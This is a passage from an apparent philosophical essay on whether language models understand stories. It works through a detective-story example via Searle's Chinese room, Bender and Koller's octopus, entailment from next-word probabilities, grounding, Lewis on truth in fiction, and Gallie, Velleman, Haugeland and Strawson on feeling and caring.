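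Metaphysician Undercover could still call this the same old thing, done better, but if that includes finding proofs no one had found, the phrase no longer identifies anything the systems cannot do. Dennett's comparison with evolution gives the sceptic a better argument, since evolution produced the eye without any knowledge of optics. The comparison fits proofs less well, though, because a proof, unlike an eye, sets out the reasons for a conclusion, so whatever wrote it had to get the reasons right as well.

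The system may nevertheless have had no idea why researchers cared about the hypothesis. They cared because so many other results depended on it. Fortnow reports that some of them posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that they understood the argument well enough to see which parts were unnecessary. A system that also simplified the proof, or that could identify which of the dependent results were worth rescuing, would give better evidence of grasping the point than one that only found the original proof.

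### Whether the understanding belongs to the people who wrote the text

A defender of the cog argument can also admit that understanding is involved but attribute it to someone else. The physicists who designed the calculation knew about bombs, even if the women who cubed the numbers did not. Another forum member, apokrisis, takes a similar view of language models, comparing them to a television, which shows an image without seeing anything. In this view, a model displays images of the smart things that the cleverest humans could have said, and the people who look at the display supply the meaning.

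Pierre-Normand agrees that the wisdom in a model's replies originates with human authors, but thinks the comparison leaves something out. He quotes a response from GPT-5, which suggests that a language model is more like an instrument than a mirror because it can work out what a statement entails and help to plan and check work. GPT-5 is not a neutral source on this question, and according to the same response, such a system helps to carry out reasoning without having reasons of its own. The distinction is still useful, because a television shows the same programme whatever the viewer asks, whereas a model's reply depends on the question, even if no one who wrote its training text ever considered that question.

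The calculating room is also an imperfect parallel. Somebody wrote down each step of that calculation and knew why it was there. The steps by which a language model gets from the piano to a name came from training instead, and researchers are still trying to find out what they are.

How much of the understanding belongs to the people who wrote the training text varies. If a model names Dr Sheppard because its training text included the ending of *Roger Ackroyd*, the understanding was Christie's and her readers'. The writers' share is smaller with the cup story. A model can learn what an alibi is from texts by people who had never heard of Ada, but something still has to apply that idea to Ada and the piano. For the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, human researchers supplied the problem and the surrounding mathematics, but they could not have supplied an understanding of the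 proof because they did not have one yet. Similarly, a student who proves a new theorem owes a great deal to teachers and textbooks, but we do not say that the teachers understood the theorem on the student's behalf.

A model may adopt writers' ideas more easily than their purposes. Pierre-Normand thinks that pretraining introduces a model to the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and to the conventions of each genre, but doesn't give it the human needs that make these matter to people. On this view, a model could know exactly why a mystery writer mentions the alibi in the middle of a dull sentence and still have no reason of its own to hide an alibi there.

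## Understanding what the words are about

John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980 as an attack on computer programs that answered questions about short stories. He thought a computer could answer every question about a story without knowing what any word in it meant. A clerk who doesn't see the point of his work understands more than that, because he can usually read the words on the forms he processes.

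### Programs that read about restaurants

At Yale in the 1970s, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson wanted a program to follow stories using background knowledge, as people do. They stored this knowledge in scripts, or outlines of familiar events. A restaurant script has roles, such as customer and waiter, and a usual sequence in which the customer comes in, orders, eats, pays and leaves. It also has branches for visits that go wrong. The program was called the Script Applier Mechanism, or SAM, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*.

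*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) illustrates the method with two stories about a man who orders a hamburger. In the first, the hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. In the second, he is very pleased with it, leaves a large tip and pays his bill. Neither story mentions eating, but people asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no to the first and yes to the second. A program with the script can give the same answers. In the first story, the burnt food and unpaid bill match a branch of the script in which the customer leaves without eating. In the second, the tip and the paid bill match the usual order of events, which includes eating the meal, so the program answers that he ate.

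The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that Schank wrote that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge". The program did infer an event that the text leaves out, as a reader of the cup story must. But a script helps only while events follow a familiar course. A detective script could cover the theft, the questioning and the gathering of the suspects without identifying the culprit.

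### The man in the room

Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he is alone in a locked room.

1. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing. They call it the script, but he doesn't know that.
2. They give him a second batch, which they call the story, and rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, which they call the questions, with more rules for choosing symbols to send back. They call these symbols the answers.
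4. For comparison, they also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

With practice, his Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the Chinese stories are about hamburgers. He has everything the program could give a computer, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Given the cup story in Chinese, he would answer with the characters for "Cora" without knowing about the theft.

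Searle's argument goes further than Block's lookup table, which shows only that a bad mechanism can produce good answers. Searle thinks no set of formal rules is enough for understanding, however good the mechanism. In his view, the man could keep a ledger in Chinese symbols of who was where, update it correctly after every sentence, and still not understand the story. Searle also rejects the idea that the computer might understand a little. He writes that he understands German only partially, but that the computer's understanding "is zero".

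The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese words such as the one for hamburger.

This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand something, nothing going on inside him does either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two challenges to that assumption. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations so that we can catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole suggests asking the man, in Chinese, how tall he is and what he had for breakfast. The answers would not be his, so any understanding behind them need not be his either.

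Searle finds this absurd. He thinks that by the same reasoning his stomach would understand too, since digestion can also be described as information processing. The comparison seems weak. The room's output, read as Chinese, correctly answers an unlimited range of questions about stories, and no way of reading the stomach's output would do that. Still, the systems reply establishes only that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands. It gives no positive reason to think that it does.

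Other critics concede that a computer in a locked room understands nothing and propose putting it in a robot, with a camera to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up. Searle replies by moving the man into the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this and is still matching shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objects that Searle has shown only that a man in the middle is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that some other link might still work.

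### When nobody writes the rules

Schank's team, who knew what restaurants were, wrote SAM's restaurant knowledge by hand. A language model instead learned to get from the piano to "Cora" through training.

Andy Clark thinks this kind of difference matters. He agrees with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but he doesn't think the same is true of neural networks, whose fine-grained, flexible structure is more like a brain's. Paul and Patricia Churchland likewise think the room uses the wrong sort of computation. They compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet produces such waves, but at a frequency far too low to see.

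A rough calculation supports the comparison. A model with 70 billion adjustable values performs about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man doing one per second, without sleeping, would need about 4,400 years per token, and more than half a million years for the 120 tokens of the cup story. Our hunch about what this man would understand is a poor guide to whether the whole calculation amounts to understanding.

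Searle would not have been persuaded. He had considered a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, and replied that a man could do the same by turning the taps on a huge set of water pipes, without understanding Chinese. A man could also run a trained network by hand, so learning the rules from text doesn't defeat the argument. But it weakens Searle's claim that a computer's symbols have meaning only in the minds of the people who program and use it, because no programmer gave a language model its connection between pianos and alibis. If the meaning has a human source besides the user, that source must be the millions of people who wrote the training text.

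### The octopus on the cable

Text cannot pass on meaning by itself, according to Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which relates form to something outside language. In their notation, meaning is a set of pairs,

M ⊆ E × I

where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. A model that learns only by predicting text sees the expressions and never the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn how they pair up.

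Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one person's replies so well that it can cut the cable and take that person's place. Small talk goes smoothly. Then the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it falls back on a stock phrase of praise. Later, an angry bear attacks and the person begs for help making a weapon out of sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

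The story includes a prediction that a system trained only on text will be helpless when a conversation turns to something new and practical. This held for GPT-2, but it is hard to maintain for the systems of 2026, which can prove theorems nobody had proved before. The octopus also had much less to learn from. It overheard two people chatting, whereas a model's training text includes repair manuals, physics textbooks and many descriptions of coconuts.

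Bender and Koller's other claim is harder to dismiss. They argue that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from several objects, because nothing it had learned connected the word with the thing. Someone could converse very well and still lack that connection. But the claim applies only to systems that learn purely from predicting text, and arguably not to the many current models that are also trained on human judgments.

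### Which sentences follow from which

Part of a sentence's meaning is how it relates to other sentences. "Cora stole the cup" entails "Somebody stole the cup", because the second is true in every situation where the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, under certain assumptions, one can work out such entailments from a perfect predictor's probabilities alone.

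In the simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose the cup's disappearance has three equally likely explanations, and a speaker who knows the right one says two sentences, possibly the same sentence twice.

| What happened | What the speaker might say |
|---|---|
| Cora stole it | "Cora stole the cup" or "Somebody stole the cup" |
| Ada stole it | "Ada stole the cup" or "Somebody stole the cup" |
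| Ben mislaid it | "Nobody stole the cup" |

The text "Cora stole the cup. Somebody stole the cup." has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. Saying "Cora stole the cup" twice also has a probability of 1/12. In the other direction, "Somebody stole the cup. Cora stole the cup." has a probability of 1/12, but saying "Somebody stole the cup" twice has a probability of 1/6, because a speaker could do so in two of the three situations. The general rule is

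x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y. Anyone who knew how often these sentences follow each other could tell that the first entails the second and not the reverse, without knowing what a cup is.

Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, and they rarely repeat themselves word for word. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore also consider speakers who try to be informative and brief. For them the test becomes

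p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding y with stopping. They are equal when y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

The proof assumes a predictor with exactly the right probabilities and speakers who gain nothing by repeating what a listener already knows. Getting those probabilities by counting sentences would be impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailments between four-word sentences would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10^17. An actual model would have to generalise from much less.

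Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The models' probabilities distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, and models that predicted text more accurately tended to do better on the general collections of sentence pairs. But on those collections, the models gave a sentence a higher probability if the earlier text entailed it, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

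This is probably because people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. The researchers searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that followed logically from the five before them, and found between 2 and 19 per thousand, depending on the source. Speakers who avoided all redundancy would produce fewer than one in 10,000. Fictional detectives repeat themselves when they sum up a case, as in "Ada was at the piano for the whole hour, so she was at the piano when the cup vanished."

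Merrill and colleagues reversed the test after seeing the results, so the experiment does not confirm the original theory of how people speak, but it does support the broader claim that next-word probabilities carry information about entailment. A small statistical model given only the probabilities, not the sentences, learned weights broadly similar to those in the reversed test.

This answers Bender and Koller only if meaning consists of which sentences follow from which. If a distant planet were exactly like ours, with its own pianos and its own copies of every book, a model trained there would assign the same probabilities as one trained here, but its texts would be about different pianos. No one could tell from the patterns among sentences which planet's pianos a text was about. The same is true of human readers on the two planets, whose brains could also match in every detail. Their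 words refer to different things because the words came from different places.

### How an internal state could be about a piano

Many philosophers accept that reference depends on causes. A photograph of one identical twin resembles both twins equally, but it is a picture of the one who stood in front of the camera. A text-only model has had no direct contact with pianos, so a strict causal theory would imply that none of its internal states is about pianos.

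Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that the causal chain may just be longer. Pianos cause people to write about pianos, and the writing shapes the model. They add that a sensible theory has to allow for indirect links. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, since falling air pressure causes both. They also suggest that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what produces the text it receives, much as scientists infer the existence of things too small to see. But they think it is unclear whether the octopus could represent the catapult, and they say there is limited direct evidence that models form explicit hypotheses about the world.

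A long chain is not enough for understanding, because a printed encyclopedia also has one and understands nothing. One influential approach also requires an internal state to have the function of tracking what it represents. For example, toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection preserved these states because they helped earlier toads catch flies, so their function is to track such objects.

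Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" think training gives a model's internal states the wrong function for understanding, since it rewards only predicting the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein reply, much as Sutskever had argued, that tracking the world can help a model predict the next word. If training keeps certain states because they track pianos, tracking pianos is part of their function. They also note that people learn a great deal by picking up statistical patterns, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing.

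The reply leaves some doubt about whether a model's task is to track pianos or what people write about pianos. These differ wherever writers are wrong. If most novelists believed that a piano could play itself, pretraining would reward a model for continuing stories as if this were true.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people mean by grounding, including links to the senses and links among words. They argue that reference, the connection between an internal state and a thing in the world, is the relevant one here. A state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so because of how the system developed. They think that post-training on human feedback can give a model's states this function. Raters can prefer true answers, so success no longer depends only on matching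 existing text. On this view, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They argue that knowledge can be evidence for further knowledge just as well as direct experience can. People have put a great deal of knowledge into texts, so a system that learns from those texts need not start from its own sensations. Historians rely on this when they write about battles fought centuries before they were born.

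In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) doubts that post-training makes such a difference. He thinks it mostly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representation of language largely unchanged, and points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. This would be a serious problem for Mollo and Millière if post-training were only a light adjustment, but developers now spend far more of their computing power on it. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers also ties a model's states to the facts more directly than training on human raters' approval does.

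### A name and a person

Even if "piano" refers to pianos, a model that prints "Cora" may not have identified anyone. Metaphysician Undercover therefore complained that Pierre-Normand had switched tasks, because a name is a symbol and "who" concerns what the symbol stands for. Pierre-Normand admitted to "a bit of covert reframing" but thought the two tasks were closely related.

The distinction is real and can be tested within a story, because a story can refer to the same person in several ways. A reader who has identified the thief can finish "The thief is" with "Cora", "The thief is the" with "secretary", and "The thief is the woman whom people tend to" with "forget". If a later chapter revealed that Cora's real name was Edith Vane, the reader would expect the constable to arrest Edith Vane. A system that had only found the most likely name would have no basis for switching to the new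 one. In the experiments on who believes what, models linked characters to objects using internal labels separate from the names, which is roughly what following a person through a text requires.

Outside fiction, identifying a person takes more. If a newspaper reports that John Smith stole a cup, the police have to find out which John Smith. A reader who couldn't recognise him in the street can still talk about him by using the name as the reporter did. We talk about Aristotle in the same way, through a long chain of other people's use of the name. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that a language model's words might have meaning in the same way if the model belongs to our linguistic community, whether or not it has a mind.

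### A thief who does not exist

Cora is a fictional character. Neither the writer nor the readers of the cup story ever met her, so a model is no worse placed than they are. It is reasonable to object that a model has had no contact with the murderer in a court report, but the objection makes no sense for a detective novel, because its murderer is invented.

There is still a right answer about who took the cup. In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), the philosopher David Lewis explains how this can be. Storytellers pretend to report things that they know to have happened. Lewis considers possible worlds in which somebody really does know these things and tells the same story as fact. A claim φ is true in a story if

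some world where φ holds and someone tells the story as known fact is closer to the actual world than any world where someone tells it as known fact and φ fails

The cup story breaks off before naming the thief, but "Cora is the thief" is already true in it. Worlds in which she did it can be ordinary. Ada could have done it only if she were in two rooms at once or somebody had hidden a gramophone that the text never mentions, and either would depart further from what we would expect.

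Lewis gives a second version, in which the background comes from what people in the author's community generally believed. The two versions can differ on whether a detective's solution is correct. In Conan Doyle's "The Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell rope and killed a woman. A later critic identified the snake as a Russell's viper and argued that this species cannot climb ropes. Holmes may therefore have got the case wrong if the background is the facts about snakes, but he was right if it is what Conan Doyle's readers commonly believed.

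The second version favours a system that learns from text. In this version, the story and a community's shared beliefs together settle the answer, and communities write down many of their shared beliefs. A model with no direct experience of snakes could still have the background that the solution depends on. Lewis's account also leaves some questions without an answer, because neither the story nor the background settles them. There is no fact about the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, the Scotland Yard detective in the Holmes stories, and there may be none about the culprit in *Edwin Drood*.

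The grounding objection therefore loses nearly all its force for the name "Cora". It still applies to the other words in the sentence and in the clues, because "thief", "glass" and "piano" mean the same in a novel as in a newspaper. Suppose the inspector adds that it began to rain at three o'clock and that the gravel beneath the broken glass is dry. The window must have broken before three. Working this out takes some knowledge of real rain and real glass, even though the rain in the story is fictional.

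A text-only model can have a good deal of such knowledge, since books describe rain wetting the ground and glass keeping water off. Books even convey some of the structure of colour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3, trained only on text, was given a few examples linking shades of red to numerical colour codes and could then link blues to codes as well. But GPT-3 had never seen anything red, and Pierre-Normand concedes in the forum discussion that a language model can no more imagine something purple than a person blind from birth can.

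Someone can lack a sense and still understand a mystery that involves it. A reader deaf from birth can understand why the piano clears Ada if they know that a piano is audible in other rooms and that somebody normally has to sit at it. We would say that this reader understood the cup story but did not know something about music. However, a deaf reader has still touched pianos or tables, walked through doors and been caught in the rain, so the example does not show that a reader could do without all the senses.

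Having a body can also help a reader interpret clues. In the Chinese mystery, the man faking a limp held his crutch on the wrong side. A reader who isn't sure which side is right can pick up an umbrella, pretend to have a bad leg and find out. A model without a body depends on somebody having written the answer down, as doctors have in this case. Bodily knowledge that people never put into words would give human readers an advantage, and a mystery whose solution depended on such knowledge would be a good test of how much grounding contributes.

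Many current models can also take in pictures, so they can point out the piano in a photograph of the drawing room, which the octopus could not have done with a coconut. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the grounding objection fragile because it depends on a limitation that only some models have. Searle's answer to the robot reply would apply here too, because the photograph reaches the model as numbers, and the man in the room could process those without knowing that they came from a piano. Anyone who accepts that answer will deny that the model understands the word "piano", even if it picks out every piano and follows every clue about one. That is a reason to reject the third premise of the detective-novel argument, but not to expect the model to get the name on the last page wrong.

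## Following a story and caring how it turns out

A first-time reader of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* may never suspect the narrator. The ending surprises them, but they can see how the earlier chapters led to it, and nobody would say they had failed to follow the book. W. B. Gallie's *Philosophy and the Historical Understanding* (1964) centres on this kind of reader. Other philosophers think that understanding a story takes more than following it. Some require the right feelings, others a life in which things can go well or badly, and others a conscious experience of what the words mean.

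### Why prediction is the wrong measure

Gallie was writing about history, which he regarded as a kind of story. Carl Hempel had argued that historians explain an event by bringing it under general laws, which makes an explanation much like a prediction. Gallie thought that no narrative works this way, according to a blog post, *On W. B. Gallie’s Philosophy and the Historical Understanding* (2013). Later events in a story need the earlier ones to make sense, but the earlier ones do not make them certain. The ending should be acceptable given what came before, but it need not be predictable. Readers look forward to the ending almost from the start, and their interest in the people keeps them following the story.

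He compared a reader to a spectator at a cricket match, who can easily follow a play that nobody expected. If the spectator is puzzled, a friend can explain the rule so that they can go on watching. A gambler mainly wants to know the result. Historians' explanations help readers follow a story, as the friend's explanation helps the spectator follow the match. According to a 1964 review of the book in The Spectator, a historian may have to add some background about institutions, or retell a story that is too marvellous for adults to accept.

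Pretraining rewards a model for predicting well, which is the gambler's skill. The model has to predict every token and not only the ending, so it must pay attention throughout, but its score still depends only on how well it predicts what comes next. Suppose the cup story continues after "Cora". In one ending, she says that she took the cup to see whether anyone would even think of suspecting her. In another, she says that a comet told her to take it. A good predictor might give each ending a probability of 1 in 1,000, so both would have a log loss of 6.9, even though most readers would accept the first ending and reject the second.

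A defender of prediction could reply that the score needs adjusting. Schwartz and colleagues divided the probability of an ending given the story by its probability on its own. The story makes Cora's wish to be noticed much more likely, but it doesn't make the comet more likely. This ratio captures part of what Gallie meant, but it would also favour an ending in which Cora stole the cup because she disliked gravel, since the story mentions gravel. A reader needs some idea of why people steal to see that this isn't an acceptable motive.

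Detective stories are a special case because their authors usually suggest that a careful reader could work out the answer. Naming the culprit is therefore a fair test of whether a reader can solve the mystery, but a poor test of whether they followed the story, since readers who guess wrong can usually follow the solution.

Prediction is an even worse measure of understanding when someone reads a book twice. Velleman (2003) reports in *Narrative Explanation* that the philosopher Louis Mink cared less than Gallie about how people follow a story the first time, because historians often tell stories whose endings everyone knows. For Mink, comprehension means grasping the events together through their relation to the outcome. In *Treasure Island*, for example, each major event helps, hinders or otherwise bears on the hunt for the treasure. Someone rereading *Roger Ackroyd* can predict the culprit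 from page one, yet may understand the book much better the second time because they can see what the narrator is doing in each conversation.

### The pattern of feeling

Velleman thinks that a story also conveys a kind of understanding through the feelings it arouses and settles. He takes an example from Aristotle, in which a statue of a man called Mitys falls on Mitys's murderer and kills him. The murder did not cause the statue to fall, but the two events make a good story. The astronomer Aristarchus proposed that the planets circle the sun, and Copernicus proposed it again many centuries later, but those two events hardly make a story. Velleman thinks this is because the murder makes us indignant and the murderer's death satisfies our indignation, while the two proposals don't complete any such pattern of feeling.

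Some emotions suit beginnings and others suit endings. Fear makes people run away, and hope lasts only until the hoped-for thing happens or fails to happen, so both lead to something else. Grief and gratification respond to a loss or gain that is already settled, so a story can stop there. The final emotion also depends on the earlier ones. At the end of the cup story, a reader who has worried about Ada may feel relief that the household's gossip has not ruined her.

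Velleman holds that audiences understand a story's events by recognising the sequence of feelings from their own lives and by arriving at a settled attitude to the whole. He thinks people remember these sequences partly in the body, and not in anything like Schank's scripts. A language model can learn from text that relief tends to follow fear, and can put a sentence expressing relief in the right place. If Velleman is right, the model would still lack this kind of understanding unless it could go through the feelings.

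But Velleman also warns that such feelings can mislead people into thinking they know how events came about when they have only settled how they feel about them. The plot of *Oedipus Rex* needs an implausible series of coincidences, but we accept it because we know what it is like to bring about the very thing we were trying to avoid. For the same reason, he is uneasy about lawyers who win cases by telling a good story. A reader could easily make this mistake in version two of the cup story. They might enjoy the idea that the secretary everyone forgets has outwitted them all, and so accept "Cora" even though she was at the piano.

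Some stories leave the reader to complete the feeling. Herodotus says that the Persians captured the Egyptian king Psammenitus and made him watch a procession of prisoners. He stood silent as his daughter passed dressed as a servant and his son went to be executed, but wept when he saw one of his old servants. Herodotus does not explain why. Montaigne thought the king was already so full of grief that he could not bear even a little more. The critic Walter Benjamin suggested, among other explanations, that great grief comes out only when a person relaxes. Velleman concedes that the tale does not strictly fit his definition of a story, and treats it as inviting the audience to finish one. The tale gives a reader plenty to understand, but it has no single right answer against which a test could compare a model's continuation.

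### A reader with something to lose

The American philosopher John Haugeland went further in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), arguing that some texts make sense only to a reader who has a self to protect. He distinguished four ways in which understanding a piece of language depends on something larger, and called them holisms. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, covers them using his examples. The four holisms apply to the cup story as follows.

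| Kind of holism | What the reader has to draw on | In the cup story |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional interpretation | A person's other beliefs and desires, taken together | The household accuses Ada because it knows about her debts and thinks she wants money |
| Common sense | Any piece of everyday knowledge, which nobody can specify in advance | Glass flies away from the blow that breaks it |
| Situation | The whole course of events | The piano matters only because the thief had to be in the study at the time |
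| Existential | The reader's own sense of who they are | It is humiliating to hear one's own household call one a thief |

Lemelin (2025) notes in *Haugeland's understanding* that Haugeland used mystery novels to illustrate situation holism. They suit this purpose because mystery writers scatter ambiguous clues, and only the whole plot determines which words need careful reading. The detective-novel argument is mostly about this kind of understanding.

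Haugeland illustrates existential holism with a story about a friend whose white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. Haugeland thinks the story is funny mainly because she was embarrassed, and that only a being with a sense of itself that can be awkwardly compromised can be embarrassed. A translator into German would have to choose among several words for "sheepish", which suggest that a person is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland claims that nobody could choose correctly without appreciating how embarrassing the incident was. He concludes that only a being that cares about who it is can read, and that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn".

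This test now weakens Haugeland's argument. Lemelin grants that current language models meet the interpretive challenges Haugeland set. For example, ChatGPT can explain that in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", "it" refers to the raincoat, not the bathtub. Either a model that chooses the right word for "sheepish" has a self, or the choice never required one. The second is more plausible, because people have written at length about embarrassing incidents, and a model can learn from that writing which events embarrass people and which words describe them.

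Lemelin responds that caring changes what reading is and isn't just a component added to a system that can already read. A person and a model that produce the same translation are therefore exercising different capacities. A common objection is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine could understand in its own way. Lemelin denies that the person's and the model's capacities are equivalent. This position is consistent, but it means that no performance could count as evidence that a model understands. Like Searle's argument, it bears only on the third premise of the detective-novel argument.

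Researchers can test part of this position, however, because Haugeland connected caring with responsibility. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Pagondiotis, he proposed responsibility as the defining feature of human intelligence, and included in it the willingness to give up a theory that does not fit the observations. Researchers could check whether a model stops ruling Ada out when the inspector discovers the gramophone. But Haugeland also had in mind what a person can lose by making such a change. As Lemelin explains, a scientist who abandons the framework of a whole discipline may lose the professional identity that went with it, and a model that changes its answer about Ada does not face that loss.

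### The needs of a living body

Haugeland was careful to say that machines lack a personality "at present". An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) argues that, with enough time, we might make computers give a damn by building in more respect for the limits people live with, including death.

Pierre-Normand thinks the missing piece is a living body in natural and social surroundings. He draws on Aristotle, who held that plants can feed and grow, animals can also perceive, and humans can reason as well. In a person, reasoning depends on the other powers. A language model has picked up human ways of reasoning from text without having anything to feed or protect, so Pierre-Normand describes its reasoning as floating free.

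Another forum member, frank, asked whether a model would be more likely to develop human-like intelligence if it also had sight, hearing, a sense of pressure, some robotic abilities and someone to talk to. These might well help it to interpret a clue such as a crutch under the wrong arm, but sensors and feedback loops would not by themselves give it needs. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns on the heating when a room gets cold, but the cold is bad for the people who live there, not for the thermostat. An animal needs to regulate its own temperature because it dies if it stops.

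A robot that had to find its own power and repair itself to keep working would be a harder case. Anyone who thinks that needs are essential would have to say what this robot still lacked. One obvious answer is that it feels nothing when its battery runs low, but that is a point about consciousness rather than needs. Such a robot probably wouldn't understand Ada any better either, because she is afraid of disgrace, and needing electricity would teach it little about that. Social needs matter at least as much as bodily ones in most detective stories.

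A reader can solve a mystery without sharing the characters' needs, as long as the reader knows what those needs are. A detective who has never been short of money can still see that debt gives a suspect a motive. Similarly, a model that has never been hungry may know that hunger can lead people to steal food. Having needs of its own would give the model a reason to care how the story turns out.

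### Two listeners to the same broadcast

Consciousness might matter to understanding even without any needs. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds, but only Jacques understands them, and Strawson argues that this makes his conscious experience different from Jack's. In a later lecture, *Cognitive phenomenology*, Strawson says that our experience is cognitive "through and through" and includes experiencing words as meaning something.

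Hardly anyone denies that the two men's experiences differ. According to *The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology*, an introduction to the debate, philosophers disagree about the nature of such experience and its role. Grasping a meaning may be a distinctive kind of experience. A more cautious view is that Jacques just has different sensations and feelings than Jack. He hears separate words where Jack hears a continuous stream, and he may picture a flooded town or feel worried about it.

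Someone who thinks understanding is an ability can accept either description. On this view, Jacques understands because he can report what the minister said, contradict it or act on it, whatever it feels like to listen. Wittgenstein's denial that understanding is an inner process fits this view. In *Mental Reality*, by contrast, Strawson takes the main candidates for mental phenomena to be "in the head" and sets aside the suggestion that behaviour itself might count as mental.

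Suppose a drug gave Jack a strong feeling of understanding the broadcast, but he had no idea what the minister had said. We would not say he had understood it, so the feeling is not enough. Suppose instead that an experienced interpreter translates the broadcast perfectly while thinking about dinner. She notices no special experience of meaning, but we would say she understood it. Strawson could reply that she did experience the words as meaningful but paid no attention to the experience, and her translation can't show whether he is right. Her case shows that we don't check for a feeling before we say someone understands, but it leaves open whether a being with no experience at all could understand anything.

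People who can explain a broadcast normally also experience it as meaningful, so the question rarely comes up with them. A language model may be able to explain one without that experience. What it writes about its feelings is poor evidence, because it learned to write from people who often describe theirs. In *Doing and Feeling*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that a conscious state is one that it feels like something to be in, and that a system can detect and report its internal states without feeling anything, as a burglar alarm does. He rejects Ned Block's distinction between consciousness as feeling and consciousness as having information available for use. A model that uses Ada's alibi throughout its answers might have Block's second kind, but Harnad would not call that consciousness.

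If Harnad is right, Hinton's claim that AI models are already conscious needs better support than what the models write about themselves. But a model's answers are equally weak evidence that it feels nothing.

### Readers who meet some conditions and fail others

An examiner with forty answers to mark on the cup story might name Cora at once, explain every clue and see why the gramophone matters, yet be bored and not care what happens to anyone in it. It would be strange to say that she doesn't understand the story. Her lack of interest is at most a failure of appreciation. Velleman would say that she lacks the emotional kind of understanding, and Gallie might say that she has solved the story without properly following it, like a gambler who wants only the result.

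Haugeland's condition is that a reader must be able to care about things like her own reputation and future. The examiner would be mortified if somebody called her a thief, so she meets this condition even if she doesn't care about the story, and she is not a counterexample. Almost every human reader meets it too, so people provide almost no evidence about whether a being that cared about nothing could understand a story. Intuitions about bored readers therefore don't settle the question for language models.

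Another reader dreads what the gossip will do to Ada and is overjoyed when the inspector names someone else, but he has missed the glass, the constable and the piano. He would have been just as happy to hear that Ben did it. He has not understood the mystery, so being moved by a story is not sufficient for understanding it. He may still understand Ada better than the examiner does. We can test this by asking him why she keeps playing the piano after everyone has begun to whisper, or what she would find hardest to forgive. His feelings may have helped him notice these things about her, but a reader who gave equally good answers without those feelings would understand her equally well. Velleman would disagree, because he thinks going through the feeling is part of understanding a story as a story.

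Haugeland need not require a reader's life to resemble the characters' lives. If he did, hardly anyone could understand Herodotus, since almost no reader has been a captive king or watched their child go to execution. A reader who has lost something and felt ashamed can use those experiences to work out what Psammenitus might have felt. It is unclear how much a reader can understand this way. A twelve-year-old might answer every question about the king correctly, then reread the page forty years later, after a bereavement, and feel they had missed most of it. Some of that difference could show up in better answers to harder questions, and that part would be a difference in understanding, while the rest would be a difference in what the reading is like.

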